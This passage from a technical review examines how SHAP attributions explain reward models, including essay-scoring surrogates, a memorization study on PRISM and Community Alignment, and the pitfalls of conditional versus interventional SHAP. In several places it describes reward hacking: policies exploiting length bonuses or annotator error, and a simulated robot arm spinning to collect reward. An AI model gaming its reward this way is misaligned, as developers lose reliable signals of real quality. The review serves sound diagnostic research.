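R² can also be misleading when the data contain many prompts. Only differences between responses to the same prompt affect the policy, but raw scores also differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose half of the variance in scores comes from differences between prompts' average scores. A surrogate that predicted only each prompt's average would have an R² of 0.5, even though it could not rank any two responses to the same prompt. Developers can avoid this by subtracting each prompt's average from the scores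 and the indicators, or by fitting the surrogate to differences within pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues also work with pairs, plotting SHAP values against the difference in complexity or emotion between two responses.

### The essay-scoring study

Hemenway and Wolfe carefully applied the surrogate method to explain models that score essays. Like a reward model, these models take in text and output one number that predicts human judgement. However, they learned from scores that people gave to single essays, not from comparisons, and nobody used them for reinforcement learning.

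The essays came from pupils in Grades 6 and 8 who answered one of three writing prompts, with about 12,700 responses per prompt. Human markers gave each essay separate scores for two traits, Expression and Conventions (grammar, mechanics and usage). Hemenway and Wolfe trained a separate model for each trait on each prompt, based on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model suited to scoring text. The six models' scores agreed well with the human scores, with a weighted kappa between .78 and .89, where 1 is perfect agreement.

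They then tried four ways of reproducing the models' scores from the 61 indicators. Three condensed the indicators into a few summary variables and put those into a linear regression. The fourth was a random forest, which averaged the predictions of 100 decision trees of depth 10 or less.

| Method | R² across the six models | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Six groups of indicators chosen in advance | .33 to .57 | the essays used for fitting |
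| Clusters of correlated indicators | .26 to .55 | the essays used for fitting |
| Factor analysis | .43 to .86 | the essays used for fitting |
| Random forest on all 61 indicators | .81 to .95 | the 20% of essays held out |

The random forest had the highest R² for every model, even though its test was harder. This might be because it can represent thresholds and interactions that a linear regression cannot, or because it kept all 61 indicators separate. A linear regression on all 61 would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but it was not among the four methods. In either case, the summaries that were easiest to understand would have described the scoring models poorly.

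Hemenway and Wolfe applied TreeSHAP to the forests, with up to 500 training essays as background, and ranked the indicators by mean absolute SHAP on the held-out essays. The indicator cohesion strength ranked first in all six models, and response completeness ranked high in all of them. Expression and Conventions shared 15 to 18 of their 20 most important indicators, depending on the prompt. They differed more in emphasis, with vocabulary mattering relatively more for Expression, and clause length and readability for Conventions.

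The two leading indicators both depend on the number of sentences in the essay, which their names don't make clear. Cohesion strength combines that number with the overlap in vocabulary between neighbouring sentences. Response completeness depends only on the number of sentences, rising until the fifth and then staying level. Both could therefore rank high because the models reward longer essays. For one of the prompts, vocabulary overlap was also important on its own, which is some evidence that cohesion had a real effect there. A developer looking for a length bonus should enter overlap and sentence count as separate indicators, because combining them can hide the bonus.

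Hemenway and Wolfe also compared the models with the marking rubrics. They listed in advance which indicators represented each part of a rubric, then calculated how much of the total mean absolute SHAP of each model's 15 most important indicators came from indicators on the list. The share was 90% to 95% for Expression but only 12% to 18% for Conventions. The Conventions model, which was meant to judge grammar and punctuation, appeared to depend mainly on how connected and complete the essay was.

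They give three explanations that their data cannot separate:

- The indicators may have been too crude. The grammar check covered only some errors in subject-verb agreement, and the punctuation rules looked for patterns such as a space before a full stop. If the models responded to other errors, the forest could only predict their effect through indicators that happened to correlate with them.
- The list may have been incomplete. One researcher drew it up and nobody checked it independently, so it may have left out indicators that do bear on Conventions.
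- The models may really have given higher Conventions scores to well-developed essays, perhaps because pupils who write such essays also make fewer mistakes.

The list probably explains much of the contrast between the two traits. Cohesion strength counted as a match for Expression, whose rubric covers organisation, and as a mismatch for Conventions. It ranked first in all six models, and most of the other leading indicators were also shared, so similar SHAP results could produce very different percentages. The 90% for Expression is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers had designed several of the composite indicators with the rubrics in mind.

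Only the third explanation describes a problematic dependency. A developer who found the same pattern in a reward model would have to rule out the other two before changing any training data. They could test the first explanation with better grammar indicators and the second with independently drawn lists.

### How measurement error enters the attribution

Random error in an indicator makes its contribution look smaller. Suppose a reward model's score depends only on sycophancy, with a weight of 1, and sycophancy has a standard deviation of 1. A language model rates sycophancy with random errors that also have a standard deviation of 1. A linear surrogate fitted to these ratings will have a weight of 0.5, because half of the variance in the ratings is noise. Mean absolute SHAP falls less, from 0.80 to 0.56 if sycophancy and the errors are normally distributed, because the ratings vary more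 than sycophancy itself.

The error can also create a dependency that does not exist. Suppose that sycophantic responses tend to be longer, with a correlation of 0.5, and that the reward model ignores length itself. If the surrogate has an exact measure of length as well as the noisy ratings, length will help it to guess how sycophantic a response really is:

| Ratings of sycophancy averaged per response | Weight on sycophancy | Weight on length |
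|---|---|---|
| No error | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

With one rating per response, length receives about a third of the total mean absolute SHAP even though it has no effect on the score. This is a particular danger for reward models, because length is easy to measure exactly and the properties that go with it are not. (Correlated indicators can share credit even without measurement error, which is a separate problem.)

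Averaging several ratings reduces only the errors that are independent across ratings. If the language model tends to rate long answers as more flattering than they are, averaging four of its ratings does not remove that bias. Developers can estimate both kinds of error by having people rate a sample of responses and checking whether their disagreements with the model depend on length.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence that uninformative ratings receive little weight in practice. They had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding stereotypes. For each rule they calculated the entropy of the ratings, which is highest when all possible ratings are equally common, and their accuracy, which is how often the response that people preferred got the higher rating. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93. They also prove that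 if a rule's ratings are no higher for preferred responses than for rejected ones, training with the Bradley-Terry loss will leave the rule's weight near zero.

Li and colleagues studied learned weights rather than SHAP values, but in a linear model an indicator's SHAP values are proportional to its weight. Small SHAP values can therefore mean either that a property doesn't matter or that the annotator can't detect it. High entropy alone doesn't distinguish these cases, because responses might really differ widely on a rule that labellers don't care about.

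If developers instead build the reward model from the ratings, the ratings are its real inputs, so SHAP correctly measures how much each one contributed. But reinforcement learning will raise the ratings by any available means, including by producing text that the annotator misjudges. The policy can therefore exploit measurement error, whereas in a surrogate the error gives the developer a wrong picture of the reward model.

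### Words and spans as players

Developers can avoid indicators by making pieces of the response the players. The value of a set of pieces is then the reward model's score for the response when only those pieces are present. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang et al., 2025) replaces the missing pieces with empty spaces and keeps the others in their original positions. This explains the reward model itself, so developers don't need to check a surrogate's fidelity. In one of the paper's examples, a sentiment classifier scored a film review, and "moving" contributed +4.0 to the score and "powerful" +2.2.

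The number of players is much larger than before. A response of only 16 words has 65,536 sets of words, each of which needs its own score. Cao and colleagues reduce the number by using whole phrases or sentences as players and calculating Owen values instead of Shapley values. An Owen value averages only over orders in which the members of a group join one after another. If the 16 words form four groups of four, a program needs to consider every combination of words within a group, but it can treat each of the other groups as entirely present or absent. That takes 2⁴ × 2³ = 128 sets per group, or at most 512 for all four. With groups nested inside larger groups, Cao and colleagues estimate that the number of scores grows roughly as the square of the number of pieces.

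Owen values can differ from Shapley values, and they depend on the grouping. Suppose a response gains one point only if it contains all three of a particular set of words. By symmetry, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3. If a grammatical parser puts two of the words in one group and the third in another, the third word is added last in half of the permitted orders, so its Owen value is 1/2 and the other two words get 1/4 each. A developer who sees one word stand out should check whether it still does under a different grouping.

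A more basic objection is that words depend on one another for their meaning. Removing "not" from "this drug is not safe with alcohol" reverses the advice, so a large contribution from "not" is reasonable. But the Shapley value also uses the scores of fragments such as "drug with", which have no clear meaning. About half of its weight falls on sets with fewer than half of the other words. Reward models learn from complete responses, so their scores for such fragments may be close to arbitrary. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the reward model can score partial text sensibly. They suggest that the policy would ideally fill in the missing pieces many times, with the scores then averaged, but this would take far more computation.

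Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ShapE-GRPO*, raise a related objection about word order. The Shapley value treats players as an unordered set, but the meaning of a sentence depends on the order of its words. The four properties still hold if a program always keeps the remaining words in place, because every set of words then has one definite score. The objection still matters because this score might not measure anything of interest.

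Ai and colleagues avoid the problem by treating complete suggestions as the players, in tasks where a model offers several and the user takes the best. If three suggestions are worth 5, 4 and 3 points, the set is worth 5 in any order, and their Shapley values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1. This works well for lists of suggestions but doesn't help explain the score of a single answer.

Attributing the score to words is also a poor way to find a length bonus. If every word adds 0.01 points and the program deletes missing words, each word receives 0.01 from the bonus, so none stands out. If the program replaces missing words with blanks that count towards length, the bonus is the same in every set, so no word receives any of it. The method is more useful for stock phrases, such as an opening compliment or an apology, whose effect is concentrated in a few words.

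### Using word contributions as rewards

Most published work on Shapley values for the words of a response uses them to improve training rather than to find faults. In ordinary RLHF, the policy receives the reward only at the end of a response, which makes it hard to learn which words contributed to it. SCAR rewards each piece of the response for its contribution as soon as the policy has written that piece. On a summarisation task, this raised the average reward after training from 1.60 to 4.35, and a language model preferred the summaries to those from ordinary RLHF in 61% of comparisons. On an instruction-following task, the average reward rose from 6.93 to 7.31 and the win rate was 56%.

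*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results from a similar idea. The researchers estimated a SHAP value for each token (a word or part of a word) and used these values to divide the final reward among the tokens. Their policy beat the starting model in 54% of comparisons on each of two datasets, while ordinary RLHF won 49% on the first and 58% on the second. Their win rates rose to 56% and 65% when they combined SHAP with LIME, another attribution method, and used an automatic search to weight the two.

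Koo and colleagues convert the SHAP values into positive shares that add up to one, so a token that lowers the reward receives a small share of it instead of a penalty. In a two-token response with contributions of +1 and −2, the second token would get about 5% of a positive reward. This may speed up learning, but it discards the sign of each contribution, which a developer looking for faults would need.

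Neither method corrects the reward model. Cao and colleagues prove that the best policy under the redistributed rewards is also best under the original ones, because the rewards for each response still add up to the same total. If the original reward contains a length bonus, the redistributed one does too, and a policy that learns faster may start producing longer responses sooner.

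## What have SHAP analyses of reward models found?

Two studies from 2026 used SHAP to examine reward models that read text. Verhoeven and colleagues used it to explain how well their reward models agreed with human choices. They found that agreement was linked to which language model had written the responses, how strongly the user preferred one of them, and whether the preferred response was long or compliant. Oprea and Bâra made their reward models more accurate by adding four indicators, but they reported SHAP values only for the words in one pair of responses. Neither study trained a policy, so we don't know whether the dependencies they describe would have led to reward hacking.

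### Explaining agreement with human choices

To find out what reward models memorise, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same reward model 25 times on different subsets of a dataset, so that each preference pair was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from five. They kept each user's pairs together so that a model couldn't learn a user's tastes in training and then be tested on that user's other pairs.

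For each pair, they calculated the probability the reward model gave the human's choice. The average over the 20 runs measures performance on a seen pair, and the average over the other five measures performance on an unseen pair. The difference is called counterfactual memorization. For example, a pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.60 has a memorization score of 0.35.

The reward models started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. The two datasets differ in ways that affect the results. In PRISM, about 1,400 users rated responses from 1 to 100, and the responses to their opening prompts came from a pool of 21 language models. In the English part of Community Alignment, about 770 users picked the best of four responses, all written by the same model.

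For each of their 84 indicators, the researchers then subtracted the rejected response's value from the chosen one's. They added information from the datasets, such as the user's age and education. A small neural network used these inputs to predict the reward models' performance on each pair, and SHAP divided the network's predictions among the inputs. The paper describes the results as conditional Shapley values, which are calculated by filling in absent indicators with values that are plausible given the known ones.

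These SHAP values explain how well a reward model ranks a pair, not the reward it gives. Ranking performance can depend on length even if the reward does not. For example, suppose the better response is also the longer one in half of the pairs. Labellers always choose the better response when it is longer, but only half of them choose it when it is shorter.

Suppose a reward model scores only quality. Its ranking matches the labellers' choice in every pair where they chose the shorter response, but in only two-thirds of the pairs where they chose the longer one, because they sometimes chose it for its length. SHAP would give length a negative contribution to ranking performance, even though length has no effect on the reward.

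A reward model that weighs quality and length exactly as the labellers do shows the opposite pattern. It gives both responses equal scores when the better one is shorter, so we can count it as right on half of those pairs. It then ranks 83% of pairs correctly when the chosen response is longer and 50% when it is shorter. A positive contribution from length is therefore evidence that the reward model rewards length, but not that it does so more than the labellers do.

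The table shows how well the neural network predicted ranking performance.

| Predicted quantity | R² on PRISM | R² on Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on seen pairs | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Performance on unseen pairs | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Difference between the two (memorization) | 0.39 | 0.33 |

(The paper's appendix gives 0.39 and 0.34 for the last two Community Alignment figures.) These values are well below the .81 to .95 that random forests reached in the essay-scoring study. Some of the gap may be noise, because performance on an unseen pair is averaged over only five runs. Even so, the SHAP values describe a network that misses much of the variation in the reward models' performance.

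### What predicted good ranking

Verhoeven and colleagues grouped the indicators. For each pair, they summed the contributions within each group, so opposite effects could cancel, and then averaged the absolute sums over all pairs.

| Group | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | Community Alignment, seen | Community Alignment, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the responding model | 0.47 | 0.44 | not applicable | not applicable |
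| User margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Behaviours such as compliance and refusal | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| User's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Emotion | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The paper doesn't give the units of these values. An average of 0.83 is implausibly large for a change in probability, so the researchers probably rescaled the probabilities before fitting the network. Comparisons within a column are safe, but comparisons between columns depend on the rescaling.

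In PRISM, the most important feature was which model wrote each response. The reward models never received this information, but they could pick up differences in style. Their average scores ranked the 21 models in nearly the same order as the users' ratings did (Kendall's tau of 0.81 to 0.85). When a user preferred a response from a less popular model, the reward models' performance fell moderately on seen pairs and substantially on unseen ones. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models learned to associate each model's style with human preference and then memorised the exceptions.

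This pattern may come from a shortcut, but a reward model that judged quality well could also produce it. If some of the 21 models usually write better answers, it would rank the models in the same order as users, and it would do worst when a user went against that order. The neural network can also use model identity as a stand-in for any aspect of quality that the other indicators miss.

**User margin** is the difference between a user's ratings of the two responses, so it measures how clear the choice was. In PRISM, it mattered much more for seen pairs than for unseen ones. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorization, because an ideal reward model would apply general rules to the easy pairs and memorize the difficult ones.

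The training method may account for part of the PRISM result. The loss function for PRISM included the user margin, a technique from Llama 2, whose developers reported that it improved performance on clearly separated pairs. The loss for Community Alignment had no such term, yet user margin was even more important there. However, Community Alignment users gave no ratings, so the researchers estimated the margin from cases where several users saw the same responses. Users received a ready-made opening prompt only about 2% of the time, so there was little data for this estimate.

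In Community Alignment, users with at most a secondary education supplied 22% of the pairs. The reward models ranked these users' pairs less accurately than other people's, especially pairs they had not seen in training. Verhoeven and colleagues found no substantial difference in English proficiency or in the topics discussed, but they note that nearly all of these users came from a second wave of recruitment aimed at people with less education. They conclude that the reward models memorised this user trait through the users' prompts and preferences.

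Another explanation is that the second wave's choices were harder to predict. A reward model could then memorise individual choices without learning anything the users had in common. Either way, the result would give a developer a reason to check how that part of the data was collected.

The reward models performed better when only the chosen response fully or partly complied with the request, and worse when only the chosen response was a refusal. In PRISM, disclaimers had a similar effect to refusals. According to Verhoeven and colleagues, the models generalise to compliant responses but have to memorise refusals.

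This dependency could be dangerous, because a reward model that favours compliance might score a harmful answer above an appropriate refusal. But the evidence on refusals is limited, because only 1.65% of PRISM pairs (about 950) and 0.01% of Community Alignment pairs had one response that refused and one that didn't. The published averages also combine harmful requests with harmless ones, for which a developer would want the model to favour compliance.

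The sycophancy results show how easy this kind of analysis is to misread. On unseen pairs, performance was worse when only the chosen response accepted the user's framing without question. By the same reasoning as in the length example, this suggests that the reward models gave such responses less credit than the labellers did. Emotional validation had the opposite effect in PRISM, so the study doesn't show whether the reward models favoured sycophancy in general.

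The strongest length measure in PRISM was the number of different words in a response, counting forms such as "walk" and "walked" as one. Its mean absolute SHAP was 0.16 on unseen pairs and 0.07 on seen pairs, and the reward models performed better when the chosen response had more different words. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained a separate tool to find patterns without a fixed list of indicators. It found many very short chosen responses, some only one word long, among the PRISM pairs that the reward models ranked well only after training on them.

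The Community Alignment results are weak and mixed. On unseen pairs, performance was slightly better when the chosen response had more tokens, but slightly worse when it had more sentences or more distinct words. The evidence for a length dependency therefore comes mainly from PRISM.

Verhoeven and colleagues call the PRISM result overgeneralisation, meaning the reward models apply "longer is better" to unseen pairs even when it is inappropriate. This is plausible, but the SHAP values don't establish it. The reward model that weighed length exactly as the labellers did also performed worse when the chosen response was shorter. If it then memorised those pairs, it would show the same difference between seen and unseen pairs without overvaluing length.

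### How reliable are the rankings?

The paper also measured how well each group of indicators predicted performance alone, and the results conflict with the SHAP ranking. For unseen PRISM pairs, length and complexity had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.36 but an R² of 0.00, while user margin had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.11 but an R² of 0.30. The paper doesn't explain the reversal.

The way labellers chose responses might explain the result for length. If both labellers and reward models favour length, a longer chosen response gets a length bonus from the reward model, but its lead in quality is probably smaller because its length helped it win. These two effects could cancel when length is the network's only input. Adding model identity, which is a rough guide to quality, would let the network separate them. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and until someone does, the SHAP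 ranking is weak evidence that length matters more than user margin.

Mean absolute SHAP also hid a rare effect. In PRISM, only 1.2% of pairs had one response in English and one in another language, and the mean absolute SHAP of the English indicator rounds to zero. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the harmonic mean rank. It ranks the contributions within each pair where the indicator differs, then averages the ranks, giving the most weight to high placings. On unseen pairs, being in English had an average rank of about 9, slightly ahead of the number of tokens at about 11.

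The main PRISM results held for a larger model. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the analysis with a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and fewer training runs. Model identity, user margin, and length and complexity were again among the best predictors of memorization. The researchers don't extend this conclusion to models with more than 10 billion parameters.

The researchers trained their reward models for three passes through the data in order to study memorization. Accuracy was highest after the first pass, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment, and then fell to 63% and 69%. A developer would normally have stopped after the first pass, and the resulting model would probably have memorized less. It could still have depended on length and compliance in unseen pairs, but the researchers report no SHAP values for models trained for only one pass.

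### Adding four indicators to a reward model

Oprea and Bâra worked with HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 160,800 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs. They began with ten language models, including several existing reward models, and trained each one with and without their four indicators (length, toxicity, refusal and prompt similarity). The score in the second version has three parts:

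score = text part + weighted indicators + interactions between text and indicators

The interactions let an indicator's effect depend on the text. For example, a refusal might raise the score after a dangerous request and lower it after a harmless one.

Oprea and Bâra measured performance mainly by ROC-AUC, which is the probability that a randomly drawn chosen response scores higher than a randomly drawn rejected one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. All ten models improved by 0.07 to 0.10. The best was a reward model based on DeBERTa, and they tested each indicator on it separately.

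| Inputs | ROC-AUC | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 0.76 | 74% |
| Text and length | 0.77 | 75% |
| Text and similarity | 0.79 | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 | 78% |
| Text and all four | 0.84 | 83% |

Toxicity was the most useful single indicator and refusal the least. Using all four indicators together raised ROC-AUC by 0.10, less than the 0.16 total of their separate gains. This suggests that the indicators partly duplicate one another, although gains also become harder to achieve as ROC-AUC approaches 1. Oprea and Bâra emphasise that all four together helped much more than any one alone, and they attribute this to interactions, but this result doesn't support that explanation.

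The size of the improvement is surprising because the four indicators barely differ between chosen and rejected responses. Chosen responses were on average only 16 characters longer. Refusal rates were between 72% and 73% for both groups, and the distributions of similarity scores were almost identical. Toxicity was close to zero in most responses, though the rejected ones had somewhat more extreme values.

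As Oprea and Bâra argue, indicators that look weak alone can still help when combined with the text. Yet an increase from 72% to 83% of pairs is large for a task on which people often disagree. The refusal rate also seems too high, and the detector may have flagged ordinary phrases or earlier turns in the conversation. The result needs independent replication before developers rely on it.

### SHAP values for words, but not for indicators

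Although SHAP is part of their method, Oprea and Bâra report no SHAP values for length, toxicity, refusal or similarity. Calculating them with the text as a fifth player would have required only 32 sets per response, and would have shown how much of each score came from length, for example, and how much from the text. The ablation doesn't show this, because it measures how much an indicator improves accuracy, not how far it moves a score. An indicator could move every score a long way without improving accuracy if the text part already contained the same information.

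The paper's formula for SHAP also lacks the Shapley weights. It defines an indicator's value as the expected change in the score when the indicator joins a set of others, without giving the probability of each set. If all sets are equally likely, the formula gives the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory. Suppose a response gains one point only when four indicators are all present. Each indicator's Shapley value is 1/4, but its Banzhaf value is 1/8, because only one of the eight possible sets of the other three is complete. The four Banzhaf values therefore add up to only half a point. The omission may be only an error in the printed formula, since the paper reports no indicator values that it could have affected.

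The paper reports SHAP values only for words, from a conversation in which a user says that they feel much better when they get drunk. In the chosen response, the assistant suggests that the user drinks to cope with stress and recommends deep breaths or mindfulness. In the rejected response, it says it is glad that the user enjoys alcohol and asks how they feel when they don't drink.

| Chosen response | SHAP value | Rejected response | SHAP value |
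|---|---|---|---|
| alcohol | +0.7175 | alcohol | +0.1355 |
| mindfulness | +0.2897 | glad | +0.0878 |
| using | +0.2897 | ask | +0.0350 |
| deep | +0.2038 | enjoying | −0.0329 |
| breaths | +0.2038 | feel | −0.0778 |
| stressed | +0.1676 | drink | −0.1410 |
| emotions | −0.1485 | | |

The contributions for the chosen response add up to about 1.72, while those for the rejected response almost cancel out. Oprea and Bâra conclude that the reward model responds to supportive and safety-minded language in context, not to isolated keywords. They argue that "alcohol" counts in favour of the chosen response because it appears in a corrective explanation, and that "drink" has a negative value because the model penalises encouraging alcohol.

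The values fit this account, but they also fit others. "Alcohol" has a positive value in both responses, so the reward model might simply give credit for staying on the subject. "Drink" appears in a question about how the user feels when they *don't* drink, which doesn't encourage drinking. The equal values for "using" and "mindfulness", and for "deep" and "breaths", suggest that the program treated each phrase as a unit and split its contribution equally, in which case the values for those four words are not separate measurements.

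The second example reports no SHAP values, only LIME, which estimates each word's effect by fitting a simple model to the scores of altered versions of the text. Both responses suggest cruel pranks on a schoolmate. The model preferred the one about tricking someone gullible out of their wallet or phone to the one about putting dog faeces in a locker. Oprea and Bâra suggest that the model penalises open humiliation more than deception. But the most negative word in the preferred response, "gullible", has a weight of −0.0035, compared with −0.0029 for the most negative word in the rejected one. Both weights are also tiny compared with the 0.0870 that LIME gave "calm" in the first example.

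Two examples from a dataset this large can't show how common a dependency is or whether it would persist if the wording changed, but they can suggest what to test next. A developer could replace "mindfulness" with another sensible suggestion and see whether the score falls, or check whether coping advice raises scores across hundreds of conversations.

The bias analysis has a similar gap. Oprea and Bâra define bias as the correlation between an indicator and the predicted score, but they never report these correlations. They instead report properties of the preference data, such as the 16-character difference in length and a correlation of about 0.017 between sentiment and being chosen. Testing whether a reward model amplifies a bias requires comparing the bias in its scores with the bias in the human choices. Oprea and Bâra report only the bias in the human choices, so their conclusion that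 combined features can lead to bias amplification remains a hypothesis.

### How well documented is the practice?

Searches of preprints and the web found no case in which a developer applied SHAP to a reward model, changed the model because of the result, and then ran reinforcement learning. The searches covered counselling but not other specialised fields such as molecule design and medicine, so an example may exist in those fields.

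Work on interpreting reward models is also young. *reward-lens* (2026) notes that most tools for examining the inside of language models are for models that generate text. These tools usually end by translating internal activity into predictions about words, which a reward model doesn't make. The paper introduces a software library that adapts the tools to reward models and tests it on two, including ArmoRM. The library traces scores to parts of the network instead of to indicators.

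Verhoeven and colleagues list several other ways to find out what reward models have learned, including regression on features that a language model annotated. Such a regression is close to a SHAP analysis, so researchers may have found similar dependencies without using SHAP.

Several studies have carried out part of this process. Cao et al. and Koo et al. used Shapley values to redistribute the reward during reinforcement learning, but not to correct it. *IR³* (2026) comes closer to correcting it. Its method compares a policy's responses after RLHF with a baseline model's, reconstructs a reward function from the differences, and scores how much each feature contributes to reward hacking. The paper reports less hacking after its corrections, with capabilities within 3% of the original model's. But the method needs a policy that has already been through reinforcement learning, so it can't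 be used to check a reward model beforehand.

*Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used SHAP to find a misleading dependency in a policy rather than in a reward. It examined two policies for picking up a ball of a given colour in a small grid containing other objects. In the decision-tree policy, the target ball made the largest positive contribution to the decision to pick it up, followed by the instruction. In the neural network policy, the instruction made a negative contribution, and the decision depended heavily on the squares around the target. SHAP exposed this fault in a way a developer could understand.

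*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) is the closest match to the full process. The researchers used preferences to learn a reward for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. The resulting policy folded the arm and spun it. Using the reward's gradients, which show how it changes with each input, the researchers found that it rose slightly with joint speed. Because speed had a very wide range, the policy could gain more reward by spinning than by reaching. They also removed irrelevant inputs step by step and tested how this changed the learned reward.

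SHAP might have missed this fault if the researchers had applied it only to the preference data. Those data contained no examples of the arm spinning so fast, so the contributions from speed would probably have looked small.

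## When do SHAP attributions mislead?

SHAP contributions always add up to the predicted score minus the base value, so checking the sum doesn't reveal whether they are misleading. Most failures arise either because a program has to fill in values for absent indicators or because a single number is used to describe an effect that varies. Developers can avoid many of these failures by choosing a calculation that fits their question, although some critics think the problems are more fundamental.

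### Correlated indicators

Interventional SHAP fills in an absent indicator with values from the background data, whatever the known indicators are. Conditional SHAP uses only values that are plausible given the known indicators.

Suppose that a model's score is simply L, the length of a response, and that it ignores D, the amount of detail. Both are standardised and normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8. For a response with L = 1 and D = 1, the expected scores are:

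| Known indicators | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| L | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0.8 |
| L and D | 1 | 1 |

Interventional SHAP gives L a contribution of 1 and D a contribution of 0. With conditional SHAP, knowing D alone raises the expected score to 0.8, because detailed responses tend to be long. L therefore adds 1 if it joins first and 0.2 if it joins second, an average of 0.6. D adds 0.8 if it joins first and 0 if it joins second, an average of 0.4, even though the model ignores D.

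The interventional result shows which inputs the model uses. A developer who wants to remove a length bonus needs this result, because changing how the model treats detail would achieve nothing. The conditional result shows how much each indicator helps to predict the score, which is useful for finding proxies. For example, a reward model never receives the name of the language model that wrote a response, but a developer may still want to know whether the scores favour one language model's responses.

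Interventional SHAP evaluates the reward model on combinations of feature values that rarely occur in real responses. In the example, it holds length at 1 and draws detail from the whole background, so detail is more than one standard deviation below average in about 16% of the combinations. Among real responses of that length, detail is that low in only about 0.14%.

This is harmless if the model ignores detail, but otherwise the scores for unfamiliar combinations can determine the result. Suppose that L and D are now either 0 or 1, that every long response is detailed and every short one is not, and that half of the responses are long. Three different models then give every real response the same score. For a long, detailed response, interventional SHAP divides the half point above the base value in three different ways:

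| Model | Contribution of L | Contribution of D |
|---|---|---|
| score = L | 0.5 | 0 |
| score = D | 0 | 0.5 |
| score = L × D | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Conditional SHAP gives 0.25 to each indicator in all three cases. We can't tell from real responses which model is right, so a surrogate fitted to those responses might take any of the three forms. The difference matters if reinforcement learning later produces long responses without detail.

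The essay-scoring study has this weakness because Hemenway and Wolfe used interventional SHAP on 61 indicators, several of which they had calculated from others. Their "evidence strength", for instance, combines references to the text with response completeness. Interventional SHAP can pair one essay's completeness with another's evidence strength, a combination no real essay could have. The random forests had high fidelity on real essays, but that doesn't show how well they imitate the scoring models on impossible ones.

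### Which version is right?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for the interventional version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They treat a model's inputs as causes of its output because the model computes its output from them, whatever the causal relations in the outside world. Measuring the effect of setting one input then requires leaving the distribution of the others unchanged, as interventional SHAP does. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but their program approximated these by assuming that the inputs were independent. Janzing and colleagues conclude that this approximation is the right quantity to compute.

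They also tested both versions on linear models with known weights, using simulated data and smartphone recordings of human activity. The interventional version came closer to the correct answer, which they defined as an input's weight times the input's distance from its average. This is what interventional SHAP calculates for a linear model, so although the experiments show that the two versions can differ a lot in practice, they can't establish which question a developer should ask.

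*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) also describes practical problems with conditional SHAP. The simplest implementation estimates an expected score by averaging the scores of examples that match the response on every known indicator. If the indicators are continuous, often only the response itself matches, even when just one indicator is known. Whichever indicator is added first then accounts for the entire difference from the base value, so all indicators receive equal contributions.

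Sundararajan and Najmi tested conditional SHAP on data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of ten inputs, but conditional SHAP gave non-zero contributions to the other seven. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten inputs received identical contributions. Treating similar input values as equal reduced the problem, but the results then depended on how similar the values had to be.

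Conditional SHAP can even get the direction of an effect wrong. In another of their examples, the score is 100x + y, and the combinations (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 adds a point to the score, yet y's contribution falls from about +16.1 to −7.9, because x is always 1 when y is 0.

The theorem that the Shapley value is unique doesn't determine which version to use. It applies only after someone has chosen v, the value of each set of indicators, and the two versions define v differently. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend comparing the response with a single baseline response. This method never gives credit to an input the model doesn't use, and they prove that it is unique under a longer list of properties. But it can still create unrealistic combinations of indicator values, and someone has to choose the baseline.

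*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) calls the choice between conditional and interventional SHAP a catch-22. Conditional SHAP requires a model of how the indicators relate to one another, while interventional SHAP depends on scores for inputs unlike any in the training data. For a developer who wants to correct a reward model, interventional SHAP is usually the better place to start, unless the indicators are so closely related that most combinations are impossible.

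The labels "conditional" and "interventional" don't reliably show which version of SHAP a study used. Kumar and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP is defined using the conditional version but calculated using the interventional one. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" only for draws that follow the causal structure of the data, and calls plain random draws a "random baseline".

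This affects how to read the memorization study by Verhoeven and colleagues. They describe their values as conditional and set aside 1,000 preference pairs to fill in absent features. If the values are conditional, part of the large contribution attributed to the responding model's identity could be due to length or style. If the program instead drew the absent features independently, this problem disappears, but the network had to make predictions for unrealistic pairs.

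### Several copies of one indicator

Measuring the same property twice can lower its SHAP ranking. Suppose a score equals length plus 0.7 times politeness, with both standardised and independent. Mean absolute SHAP is 0.80 for length and 0.56 for politeness. A developer then replaces length with two nearly identical indicators, word count and character count. If the surrogate relies on them equally, each has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.40, and politeness appears to be the most important indicator.

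When two features are correlated, such as the number of words and the number of characters, interventional SHAP splits the credit between them according to how the surrogate uses them. If the surrogate uses only the number of words, that feature gets all the credit, but refitting the surrogate might shift the credit to the number of characters. Conditional SHAP always gives two identical features equal credit, even if the model uses only one.

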